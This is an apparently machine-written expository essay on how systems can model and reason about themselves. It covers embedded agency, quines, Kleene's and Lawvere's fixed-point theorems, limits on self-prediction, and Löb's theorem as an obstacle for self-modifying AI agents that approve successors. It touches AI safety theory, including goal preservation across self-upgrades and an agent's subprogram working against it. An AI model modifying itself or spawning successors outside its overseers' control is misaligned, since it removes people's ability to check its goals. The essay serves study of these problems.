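# Reasoning about systems that model themselves: the case for new mathematics, language and philosophy

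## What is a system that models itself, and what do researchers say is missing?

A self-modelling system contains a representation of itself and uses it to predict what will happen or choose what to do. People do this whenever they plan around their own habits. Computer programs can do it too, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed since at least the 1960s what a program would need to reason well about itself. The standard tools for describing good reasoning are logic (what follows from what), probability theory (how strongly to believe something given the evidence) and decision theory (what to do given one's beliefs and goals). In their textbook forms, these tools describe a reasoner who is separate from what it studies, such as a statistician who is not part of the sample. Some researchers argue that the tools break down, or need substantial repair, when the reasoner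 is part of what it reasons about. Others doubt that this matters for the systems engineers build.

### A chess program and a program that plans its own upgrades

A chess program takes in a position and returns a move. It finds the move using a representation of the board, the rules and the opponent's possible replies. It also looks ahead through its own later moves, but it treats them like any other moves on the board, and it doesn't need to represent its own code or the processor running it. No move on the board can alter that code. The program comes closest to representing itself when it manages the clock, because it estimates how much more it can search in the remaining time.

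A program whose job is to plan its own upgrades would read its own code, propose changes and adopt the version that it predicts will do the job best. To compare two versions, it has to predict how each would behave, including what further changes each would make. An upgrade may alter the code that makes these predictions, so a flaw in that code can also distort the program's assessment of a proposed repair. The outcome also depends on what the program itself will decide. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, drew a similar distinction in *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004). He thought self-awareness was unlikely to be feasible or useful in a program that just computes an answer, and more promising in programs that keep up a persistent activity.

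A self-model is a part of a system that represents the system itself and that the system uses to predict or choose. Marvin Minsky's *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) similarly defines one thing as a model of another, for some observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions about the other. By that standard, a circuit diagram glued inside a robot's casing is a model of the robot for the person who repairs it. It becomes a self-model only if the robot's own planning code can use it. Even a laptop's estimate of its remaining battery charge is a self-model if the laptop uses it to decide when to dim its screen.

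A sentence, program or belief is self-referential when it is about itself, directly or through a chain. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself directly. When two sentences are each about the other, each refers to itself through a chain. Neither example involves a system that predicts or chooses anything, so self-reference can occur without a self-model.

Reflection is a system reasoning about its own reasoning, including whether to trust it. The word comes from philosophy, and *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) borrows the Oxford English Dictionary's account of a faculty by which "the mind has knowledge of itself and its operations". A machine that estimates its battery charge is not reflecting, because charge is not reasoning. McCarthy's formula stating that the battery could run low without the machine becoming aware of it comes closer.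 A machine with a broken sensor might use it to give less weight to the absence of a low-battery warning. McCarthy also wished that a theorem-proving program called SNARK could notice that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas.

### Programs, proofs and Bayesian learners

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow. Because it is text, it can be the input to another program or to itself. A spell-checker, for example, can check the file that holds its own code. A function assigns an output to every input, and it is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right output. Some well-defined functions are not computable. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. The upgrade planner can still predict what many particular programs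 will do, but no general method works for all of them.

A formal proof system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules, so a program can check it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system proves everything. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Provability and truth are different, and much of the difficulty with self-reference arises from this difference. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so a system that can express enough facts about whole numbers can also express facts about its own proofs.

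A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible worlds, its hypothesis class, and divides its belief among them. When evidence arrives it revises the division by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and P(h | e) is the belief in h after seeing e. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it always lands heads, and gives each a probability of 1/2. After three heads in a row, the belief that the coin is fair falls to 1/9. A single tail then rules out the other hypothesis and raises the belief in a fair coin to 1. If the coin actually lands heads three times in four, the learner is now certain of something false, and no further evidence can correct it, because the true hypothesis was never in its class of hypotheses. The "grain of truth" condition is that the true world is in the class and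 has positive probability.

To act, the learner also needs a function f that gives each available action a score. The usual score is the action's average reward across the hypotheses, weighted by how strongly the learner believes each one, and the learner picks the action with the highest score. This assumes that such a function exists, with the agent's action as its free input.

### Alexei and Emmy

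*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show the assumptions behind this picture. Demski and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He is uncertain only about which one it is, and for any particular game he knows what each button would do. He never has to think about himself, because he does not appear in the game, and he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanged by anything on the screen.

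Emmy, a robot, lives in the world that she is trying to influence. She has no controller and no function, only an environment with her in it. Which action she takes is one more fact about that environment, and since she will in the end take only one action, Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for her to "choose" one that is better than the rest. They call agents like Alexei dualistic: such an agent is separate from its world and meets it only through fixed inputs and outputs. (The best-known formal agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealised learner due to Marcus Hutter.) Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. Demski and Garrabrant give four marks of such an agent:

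- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- its parts are similar to the parts of its environment.

Each of these features causes a different problem. Because Emmy has no fixed channels, it is hard to say what the inputs to her scoring function are. If a second robot runs the same code and has had the same experiences, she may have to decide whether her choice controls one robot or two. Because she is smaller than her world, she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, while the Bayesian learner starts with a large collection of them. She can improve herself, but it is unclear how she can make sure that a change helps and preserves her original goals. Finally, an agent built out of ordinary parts can contain parts that work against it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example,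 an agent that wants to save the world needs money to do so, and sets up a subprogram whose only aim is to make money.

*Embedded Agency* warns that the marks overlap. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which is one way her input and output channels can stop being well defined. Some of the difficulties the paper lists under these headings may also have little to do with being embedded. One is the "ontological crisis", in which an agent discovers that the terms of its goal do not fit the real world. A reader of the online version commented that an agent outside its world could face the same crisis. That seems right, so not all the open problems on the paper's list count as evidence against the dualistic picture.

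Strictly speaking, every running program is embedded. The chess program runs on a chip that someone could unplug, but its designers can ignore this because its moves don't affect the chip and its task doesn't include keeping the chip running. The dualistic picture is therefore best treated as an approximation, and the disagreement is about when it stops being a good one. It is clearly not a good one for the upgrade planner, because the planner's output is its own next version.

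### Mathematics, language and philosophy

Those who say that something is missing here may be making any of three claims, and they often make more than one at once.

The mathematical claim is that certain theorems and formal objects do not yet exist. Demski and Garrabrant make this claim when they list these open problems: how an agent can reason about taking one action when it can prove that it will take another, how to combine logic with probability, and how an agent could trust a successor much more intelligent than itself.

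On language, some researchers say that words such as "agent", "choice" and "self" do not yet have precise meanings. Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) wrote in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* that "cogent definitions cannot even be attempted" for "reflection" and "representation" without much preliminary work. McCarthy made a similar claim about "self", because the skin marks the edge of a human self while the boundary of a computer system may be somewhat arbitrary. Proponents of live theory, a more recent approach, question whether researchers should look for fixed formal definitions at all.

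The philosophical claim is that nobody knows what a good answer would look like. Demski and Garrabrant also make this claim when they set aside the engineering problem of building a learning agent for the real world and ask what building one would mean.

The upgrade planner shows how the claims differ. Suppose it is about to install a new version of itself, and its owners want to know whether the new version will pursue the same goal. They may have no theorem that guarantees it. They may also have no precise sense of "the same goal" if the new version describes the world in different terms. Even if they had both, they might not know whether they want the new version to keep the goal as they wrote it or to correct their mistakes.

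One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Another reader of *Embedded Agency* was surprised that Emmy did not use a predictive model of causes and effects, and that the paper did not cite Judea Pearl's work on causality, which includes a mathematical treatment of counterfactuals (statements of what would happen under an action that is not taken). If that treatment is enough, less mathematics is missing than Demski and Garrabrant suppose. They have a partial reply. If an agent can prove that it will not take an action, it must reason about a logical impossibility to consider taking that action, and they think most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover that case. This reply applies only to agents that can prove such things about themselves.

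Progress on language can also lead to progress in mathematics. Before 1936, mathematicians used the term "effective procedure" informally. Turing gave it an exact definition, which he needed to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So far there is only hope that "agent" or "choice" can be defined as exactly. The philosophical claim is harder to settle, because a theorem about agents helps only those who already accept its definition of "agent".

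### The same demand in earlier AI

These ideas predate work on embedded agency. Minsky revised his paper repeatedly from about 1954 and published it in 1965, when further revision seemed fruitless, though he did not consider it finished. The paper is about why people give confused answers to questions about mind and body. Minsky proposed that a person answers questions about the world by consulting an internal model of it. Because the person is part of the world, this model includes a model of the person, which they can use to answer questions such as how tall they are. To answer a question about what kind of thing they are, they need a description of that self-model, which is a model of a model.

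Here Minsky ran into a difficulty that he could not resolve. The man's model of his own world-model must be able to run the world-model as a subroutine, so in that sense it contains the world-model. But his models are all part of the world, so in a more straightforward sense the world-model contains the model of itself. Minsky concluded that neither "contained in" nor his own notion of a "model" was exact enough for a technical theory. He did not see this as a paradox. He still expected advanced problem-solving programs to need self-models, because breaking problems into parts and allocating effort among them requires a program to represent and analyse its own goals and resources.

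Smith's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started from the observation that a program made out of representations does not automatically have access to them. To provide that access, he designed 3-LISP, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. At any point, a 3-LISP program could obtain a full description of the state of its own execution, including the current values of its variables and the work that remained to be done. It could inspect the description, change it, and continue from the altered state. The program could do the same with the procedures that handled these descriptions, and so on without limit, so Smith defined the language as an infinite tower of processes, each running the one beneath it. He then showed that a finite machine could implement it. Friedman, a computer scientist at Indiana University, later reported that a useful form of reflection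 did not require the tower.

3-LISP shows that a program can examine and alter its own workings in a way that has an exact meaning. It settles little about Emmy's situation, because its descriptions cover the program's execution but not the world around it, and it gives no account of how a program should choose what to change. Smith turned to Lisp as a manageable special case after spending most of five years on a more ambitious language called MANTIQ. A working version of 3-LISP then took only a few weeks. Explaining in plain English why it was designed that way took the rest of the year, which he estimated was about ten times as much work, although he argues in the same thesis that reflective systems need their theory first. His experience gives some support to the claim about language, since he had a running system well before he had the concepts to describe it.

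McCarthy asked what a robot would have to know about its own mind to do ordinary tasks. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he wrote that, for AI purposes, consciousness of self consists in a program's having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. Some programs at the time had some of these facts, but none had all of them. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, McCarthy wrote that the robot should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, observe its own goals and intentions, keep track of how it arrived at its beliefs, and be able to answer the question "Why don't I believe P?"

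One item on that list involves a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. A robot should be able to tell whether it knows a certain person's telephone number. If it knows the number or can work it out, ordinary deduction will usually show this. If not, the robot has to conclude that no sentence giving the number follows from its beliefs. But inconsistent beliefs imply every sentence, so showing that even one sentence does not follow would show that the beliefs are consistent. Gödel had proved that a sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy got around this with a method Gödel had used in 1940 for a problem in set theory. The robot infers only that if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them. That is enough for a robot that needs a reason to look the number up. The robot still has to assume that its beliefs are consistent, because it could not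 prove this from those beliefs alone.

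## Can a system contain a complete model of itself?

A common argument is that an embedded agent cannot model itself completely because the model would not fit inside the agent. Demski and Garrabrant make this argument in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*. The agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of the agent. That self-model would take up as much room as the agent, and they conclude that an agent "can't fit inside its own head".

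Whether a system can contain a complete model of itself depends on what the model has to cover. A program can hold a complete description of its own code, and the stored description can be shorter than the code. But no proper part of a finite machine can always record which state the whole machine is in. And no program can correctly predict what every program will do if one of those programs can run the predictor and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

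### A program that prints its own source

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints an exact copy of its own text. Putting the program's text between quotation marks in a print statement doesn't achieve this. In the programming language Python, the program `print('hello')` prints the word hello, which is nine characters shorter than the program. Pasting the whole program between the quotation marks makes the program longer too, so the output is still nine characters short.

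The solution is to store one piece of text and use it twice. The text is a template with a gap in it. In a Python template, `%r` marks a gap for a piece of text in quotation marks, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. Here is the template:

```
s = %r; print(s %% s)
```

It describes a program that stores some text under the name s, fills the gap in that text with the text itself, and prints the result. To get the quine, put the template, in quotation marks, into its own gap:

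```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

When this line runs, Python stores the template as `s`. The expression `s % s` fills the template's gap with a quoted copy of the template and turns the double percent sign into a single one. The result is the line itself. The template describes everything in the program except its own quoted copy, which the program can make by quoting the template, so there is no infinite regress.

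The whole program has 41 characters and the stored template has 21, so a program can recover its entire text from a description about half its length.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can use its own description in any computation, not just print it. In his theorem, every program has a number, and f is any computable function that turns one program number into another, for instance by rewriting the program's text according to some rule. For every such f, there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function. So every mechanical way of rewriting programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

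A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Kleene's e is a fixed point only in its behaviour, meaning that programs e and f(e) compute the same function even if the numbers e and f(e) differ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) gives the example of a function f that adds 1 to every number. No number stays the same, but two neighbouring programs in the list still compute the same function.

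To prove this, for each number x, let q(x) be a program that takes an input z and first runs program x on the number x. If that produces a number v, q(x) then runs program v on z. Writing out q(x) is mechanical, even when q(x) would run forever. Applying q and then f is therefore mechanical too, so some program b computes f(q(x)) from x. Let e = q(b). Given any input, program e first runs b on b, which produces f(q(b)) = f(e), and then runs program f(e) on that input.

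The upgrade planner's programmers can give it an extra input d, which the code treats as the planner's own text. Let f(d) be the planner with d filled in. By Kleene's theorem, some program e behaves exactly like f(e), so e works from a correct description of itself without opening any file. A quine is the case in which the program just prints d. Yanofsky derives John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines in the same way in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*.

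### How large must a self-model be?

The argument about size is stronger for a running system's current state than for its program. One reader of *Embedded Agency* objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can match the whole in every detail. Another replied that this works only for infinite sets, where a part can have as many elements as the whole, and that real computers have finite memory.

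A machine with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, while an 8-bit part of it has only 256. The part must therefore represent some different states of the machine in the same way, whatever code it uses. Some states still have short descriptions. For example, "all zeros" completely describes a memory that holds a million zeros. So a small part of a machine can describe some states of the whole machine exactly, but no part smaller than the whole can do this for every state.

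In an online discussion of embedded agents, one participant suggested that a world-model could contain itself in the way a quine does, with the agent evaluating it lazily. Lazy evaluation means working out a piece of the model only when a question requires it, so the agent never has to expand the whole model, which it is too small to do. Which questions the agent can answer this way, and how quickly, remains open. Another participant asked why the agent could not treat itself as a black box. The reply was that it would still need to know how its outputs depend on its inputs to predict anything it influences, and that it should be able to learn from evidence about its insides, such as a brain scan.

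MIRI similarly concedes that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. In that case, the agent's size limits its ability to work out the model's consequences more than its ability to store the model.

### A program that defies its predictor

No predictor can correctly forecast the output of every program, however much memory it has. Let P be a predictor that takes the text of a program and returns 0 or 1 as its forecast of that program's output. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program D that obtains its own text, runs P on it, and outputs the opposite value, so P's forecast for D is wrong.

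The contradiction depends on four assumptions about P, and dropping any one of them removes it:

- **P is total**, meaning that it returns a forecast for every program. Without this, P may return nothing for D. That is what happens if P works by simulating programs, because P simulates D, which runs P, which simulates D, and neither ever finishes.
- **P is always correct.** The argument allows a predictor that is wrong about D and programs like it but right about many others.
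- **P finishes in time.** Suppose D has to act within an hour and outputs 0 if P has returned nothing by then. A predictor that takes two hours can simulate D's whole hour and correctly return 0.
- **D can consult P.** If D has no access to P or its code, P's forecast can sit in a sealed envelope and be right. Hiding the forecast is not enough if D has the code, because D can then work out the forecast for itself.

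The contradiction also requires D to do the opposite of what P predicts. A program that outputs whatever P returns makes every forecast come true. MIRI gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still being built, whose builders will see the map and try to prove it wrong. If the builders chose to follow the map, it would be accurate.

Turing's proof about the halting problem has the same structure. Suppose a program H could determine whether any program will stop on any input. One could then use H to write a program that, given a number n, stops if program n would run forever on n, and otherwise runs forever. Given its own number, this program would stop if and only if it ran forever, so H cannot exist. Higuchi stresses that the contradiction comes from requiring H to always return an answer. A program that can run any other program does exist, but it runs forever whenever the other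 program does.

Rice's theorem extends this to other facts about behaviour. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program always outputs zero. Checking whether a program's text contains a certain character is easy by comparison. The upgrade planner can therefore have a perfect copy of its code and still lack a general method for finding out what that code will do.

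### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

In 1969 F. William Lawvere showed that several famous proofs share one argument. He stated it in category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures and the maps between them, but it also works with ordinary sets and functions.

Take a table with one row and one column for each member of a set A. Write E(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x, and let B be the set of possible entries. Now choose any function g from B to B, and apply it to the entries on the diagonal:

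h(x) = g(E(x, x))

Suppose that h is one of the rows, say row a. Then E(a, x) = h(x) for every x. Setting x equal to a gives

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a))

so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. If every function from A to B appears as a row, every g must have a fixed point. Conversely, if some g has no fixed point, at least one row is missing. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so it always produces a missing row:

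| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here h differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2. Adding h to a larger table does not help, because that table has a new diagonal. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Different choices of table and g give different theorems:

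| Theorem | Entry in row a, column x | What g does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | Whether x belongs to the set with label a | Swaps yes and no | No set has enough members to label all its subsets |
| Turing | Whether program a stops on input x | Swaps "stops" and "runs forever" | No program decides stopping for all programs |
| Tarski | Whether formula a is true of the number of formula x | Swaps true and false | No consistent theory of arithmetic defines truth for all its own sentences |
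| Gödel | The sentence that applies formula a to the number of formula x | Turns a sentence S into "S has no proof" | Some sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability |

Gödel's case produces a fixed point without a contradiction. The theory proves that a certain sentence G is true if and only if G has no proof in the theory. If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove G. It also cannot prove the negation of G, provided it never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when there is no such number. Löb's theorem starts from a similar sentence.

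Lawvere's theorem does not prove these results on its own. As Higuchi explains, Gödel's theorem also requires a way to code formulas as numbers and a proof that the theory can express substitution. For the abstract argument itself, *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) uses only the ability to form pairs. Yanofsky shows that the argument need not follow the diagonal, as long as it changes at least one entry in every row, and asks whether self-reference plays a role. The same doubt applies to D. D needs the forecast about itself, but someone else could supply it, so D need not have a self-model.

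The theorem also suggests how a system could represent everything it can do. With ordinary sets, a complete table exists only if B has exactly one member, but one can restrict which functions count. In one of Higuchi's examples, each set of whole numbers is also read as a list of rules. The number 14 stands for "always output 4", and 98 stands for "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Applied to an input that contains 1 and 2, the set {14, 98} gives {4, 7}. Such sets represent every function in which each number in the output depends on finitely many numbers in the input, and adding numbers to the input never removes any from the output. All these functions have fixed points. However, no rule can have the form "output 7 if the input does not contain 7", so nothing in the system can serve as D.

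### Predicting and measuring from the inside

The theorems about programs allow unlimited time and memory. Other arguments apply directly to people, instruments and other physical systems.

In 1960, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, imagined a person whose brain is completely deterministic and a scientist who can predict its future state. If the scientist shows her the prediction and she believes it, her brain changes, so a prediction that ignored this change is out of date. The scientist could instead find a prediction that will be true if the person believes it. But because its truth depends on her believing it, she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete prediction that she would be right to believe and wrong not to believe.

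This argument assumes that a change of belief changes some part of the brain that the prediction covers. It does not rule out correct predictions of her behaviour that the scientist keeps from her, or true predictions that people make about themselves. For example, if someone who hears a forecast that she will drink x cups of coffee then drinks 1 + x/2 cups, a forecast of two cups will come true. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, rejects an earlier claim that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of learning it, because adaptive control theory already deals with such effects.

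Thomas Breuer, a philosopher of physics, proved in 1995 that an instrument inside a system cannot distinguish all the system's present states. He assumed that the system has more degrees of freedom than the instrument, so some different states of the whole system leave the instrument in the same state, much as 8 bits cannot give every state of 10 bits its own label. He also assumed that each reading is consistent with the instrument's own state. The result applies to classical and quantum systems. It does not rule out an instrument that measures many features of the system from the inside, or one that measures all of it from the outside.

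Wolpert makes no assumptions about the laws of physics. He describes an inference device by its setup, such as a computer's program, and its yes-or-no conclusion. Both are facts about the universe that contains the device. The device infers a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup leads to the right conclusion in every possible history of the universe with that setup. For every device, there is a quantity it cannot infer.

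A simple example is a computer that must answer "is your display showing *no*?" by displaying yes or no. Either answer is wrong. Wolpert constructs a version about the future. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics determine what every state in which the display shows yes at noon will become by evening. These evening states form a set, and the computer must answer at noon whether the universe's evening state will lie outside it. The computer fails even if it can compute things no ordinary computer can, and even if someone has programmed the right answer into it. In this limited sense, Wolpert argues, Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future.

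However, the guarantee has to hold in every case, and the question that defeats a device is about that device's own conclusion. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity there is some device that can infer it, and notes that the limits often do not matter because people care about particular quantities. Two devices cannot fully make up for each other's limits. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) includes a proof that no two devices can *strongly* infer each other, where strong inference is the counterpart of one computer simulating another.

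### What can a system learn by observing itself?

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) assumes a finite system that is separable from its environment, meaning that each has its own internal state and they exchange information only through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To interpret those bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, or reference frame, much as measuring a length requires a metre stick. The system has to implement this reference frame with its own parts.

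They prove that a system cannot use a reference frame to determine the frame's own size or its complete input–output behaviour. Implementing the frame takes many more bits than the frame reads, so it does not have access to enough bits to count its own parts. The same limit applies when one component of a system observes another, so adding a monitoring component does not give the system a complete self-model.

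Fields and colleagues say explicitly that systems can have models of themselves and that one component can use a model of another to influence it. Their theorem rules out only building a complete self-model from observation, or confirming one that way. A quine avoids this limit because its author supplies the template, so it never has to observe itself. They also argue from Rice's theorem that a system that already has its own program still cannot in general determine the program's behaviour. But Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory, and their own theorem is about finite systems. A much larger computer could in principle list every output of a finite machine, so the obstacle for finite systems is again size.

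Some of Fields and colleagues' conclusions go further than the theorem supports. They call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory", but an incomplete model can be accurate about what it covers. A laptop's battery estimate can be good enough for deciding when to dim the screen, even though it represents almost nothing else about the laptop. They also claim that no artificial neural network can represent to itself whether it is in training or in use. But if the inputs differ between training and use, a network could learn to tell which it is in from that difference, without access to its own mechanism.

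The upgrade planner can also learn about itself without a complete self-model. It could run copies of its current code and the proposed version on a thousand sample tasks, with a time limit for each, and compare the results. This could reveal a fault serious enough to reject the upgrade, though it would not guarantee how the new version will behave on the next task.

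## Why can a reasoner not simply trust its own proofs?

Testing an upgrade on a thousand sample tasks does not guarantee how it will behave on the next one, but a proof could cover every task. Suppose the upgrade planner adopts a new version of itself only after proving that the new version will do its job. The new version will plan upgrades too, and it will rely on its own proofs, so the planner needs a reason to think that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, the planner has to prove that its own proof system is reliable, and two theorems of mathematical logic stand in the way.

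### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Let S be PA, or any consistent system that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. Let □P be the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of P in S". □P is a different sentence from P. Even if P is about prime numbers, □P is about the existence of a proof.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that if S is consistent, it does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), the sentence expressing that S is consistent. Martin Löb's theorem (1955) is more general: for any sentence P, if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. Gödel's theorem is the case in which P is "0 = 1". "If 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof", so if S proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

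Anyone who relies on S believes, for every sentence P, that if S proves P, then P is true (□P → P). By Löb's theorem, S proves this implication only for sentences it already proves, where the implication adds nothing.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- Condition 1: if S proves A, then S proves □A.
- Condition 2: S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Condition 3: S proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then P". Such a sentence exists for the same reason as Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. Now suppose that S proves □P → P. Then S proves every line below.

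| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | Assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Choice of L |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Line 2 and condition 1 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | Line 3 and condition 2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Line 4 and condition 2 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Condition 3 |
| 7 | □L → □P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | L | Lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □L | Line 9 and condition 1 |
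| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

The argument resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. The puzzle uses truth where this argument uses provability, so it reaches its absurd conclusion without any assumption. The argument about provability has to assume line 1, so its result is a theorem about when S can prove line 1.

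Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. It is not obvious whether S proves H, since H seems to be true if S proves it and false if not. But S proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem S proves H. (The theorem also lies behind the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent proves its way into taking the smaller of two sums of money.)

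None of this makes PA unreliable. Standard set theory proves that PA is consistent, and most mathematicians don't doubt it. But a reasoner confined to PA cannot prove that PA is consistent.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying programs in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

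Suppose the planner takes an action b only if S proves "if I do b, the goal G will be achieved". It is considering whether to switch on a successor that uses the same system and rule. The planner can prove that if the successor does b, then S proves b → G. But to approve the successor, it needs b → G itself. The missing step is □(b → G) → (b → G), where □ means "S proves", and by Löb's theorem the planner can prove this step only if it can already prove b → G. It would need such a proof for every action the successor might take, which would mean doing the successor's thinking in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid this, so their Vingean Principle says that a result about tiling must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do.

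*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes milder cases in which the second machine takes no actions. A machine M may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. Its assistant, which searches for proofs in S, reports that it has found a proof of A. M can now prove □A, but not A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already predict the result. M can be in the same position without an assistant if it finds a short proof that an astronomically long proof of A exists.

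Letting M act on □A as well as on A resolves both of those cases, but not two others that Weaver gives. In one, M has proved "A or □A" but cannot determine which holds. In the other, M needs to establish that A(n) is true for every number n, but has proved only that every A(n) has a proof.

No choice of S closes that last gap. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every A(n) has a proof in S. If n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, a finite check proves A(n). If it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S could conclude from this that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

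Weaver shows that it is unsafe to delete every □ from a sentence before deciding whether to act on it. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting the two references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Chains of successors

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let S₀ be PA, and let each later system consist of the one before it together with all sentences of the form "if the previous system proves P, then P". An agent that uses S₅ can approve a successor that uses S₄, which can approve one that uses S₃. After five upgrades the agent uses PA and cannot approve another agent that relies on PA. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, though an upgrade should let it prove more. Starting with a stronger system only delays the end, even if the systems are numbered with infinite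 ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions that avoid this. In both, as Weaver describes them, there are infinitely many agents, each can justify switching on the next, and their deductive power never falls below a fixed level. One can build a sequence with these properties from standard set theory, known as ZFC. Let ok(n) be the sentence "no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Let Tₙ consist of PA and, for every sentence P, the axiom

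ok(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves P, then P)

A program can check ok(n) for any particular n. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves each ok(n), and Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

The sequence is consistent if ZFC is, although it looks too good to be. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let k be the first number for which ok(k) is false. The extra axioms of T_k would then be true, because their condition fails. So T_k would prove only truths, hence so would the theory before it, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction and therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

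A consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Suppose the goal is that someone presses a button on some day, with no deadline. Agent n works on day n. It presses the button unless it finds a proof in Tₙ, within a generous length limit, that waiting will also lead to a press. Tₙ does prove this. If agent n waits, agent n + 1 will press the button or wait. If agent n + 1 waits, it has found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that waiting leads to a press, and Tₙ proves that such proofs are right. Every agent therefore waits, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. A deadline removes it, because a consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove something that a finite calculation refutes.

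The other approach, parametric polymorphism, uses a symbol κ for a number whose value the theory leaves open. In a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant suspected that this chain of agents was finite too, because some agent would eventually discover that κ was too small. The reply was that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always approve another like itself.

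### Weaver's assertibility predicate

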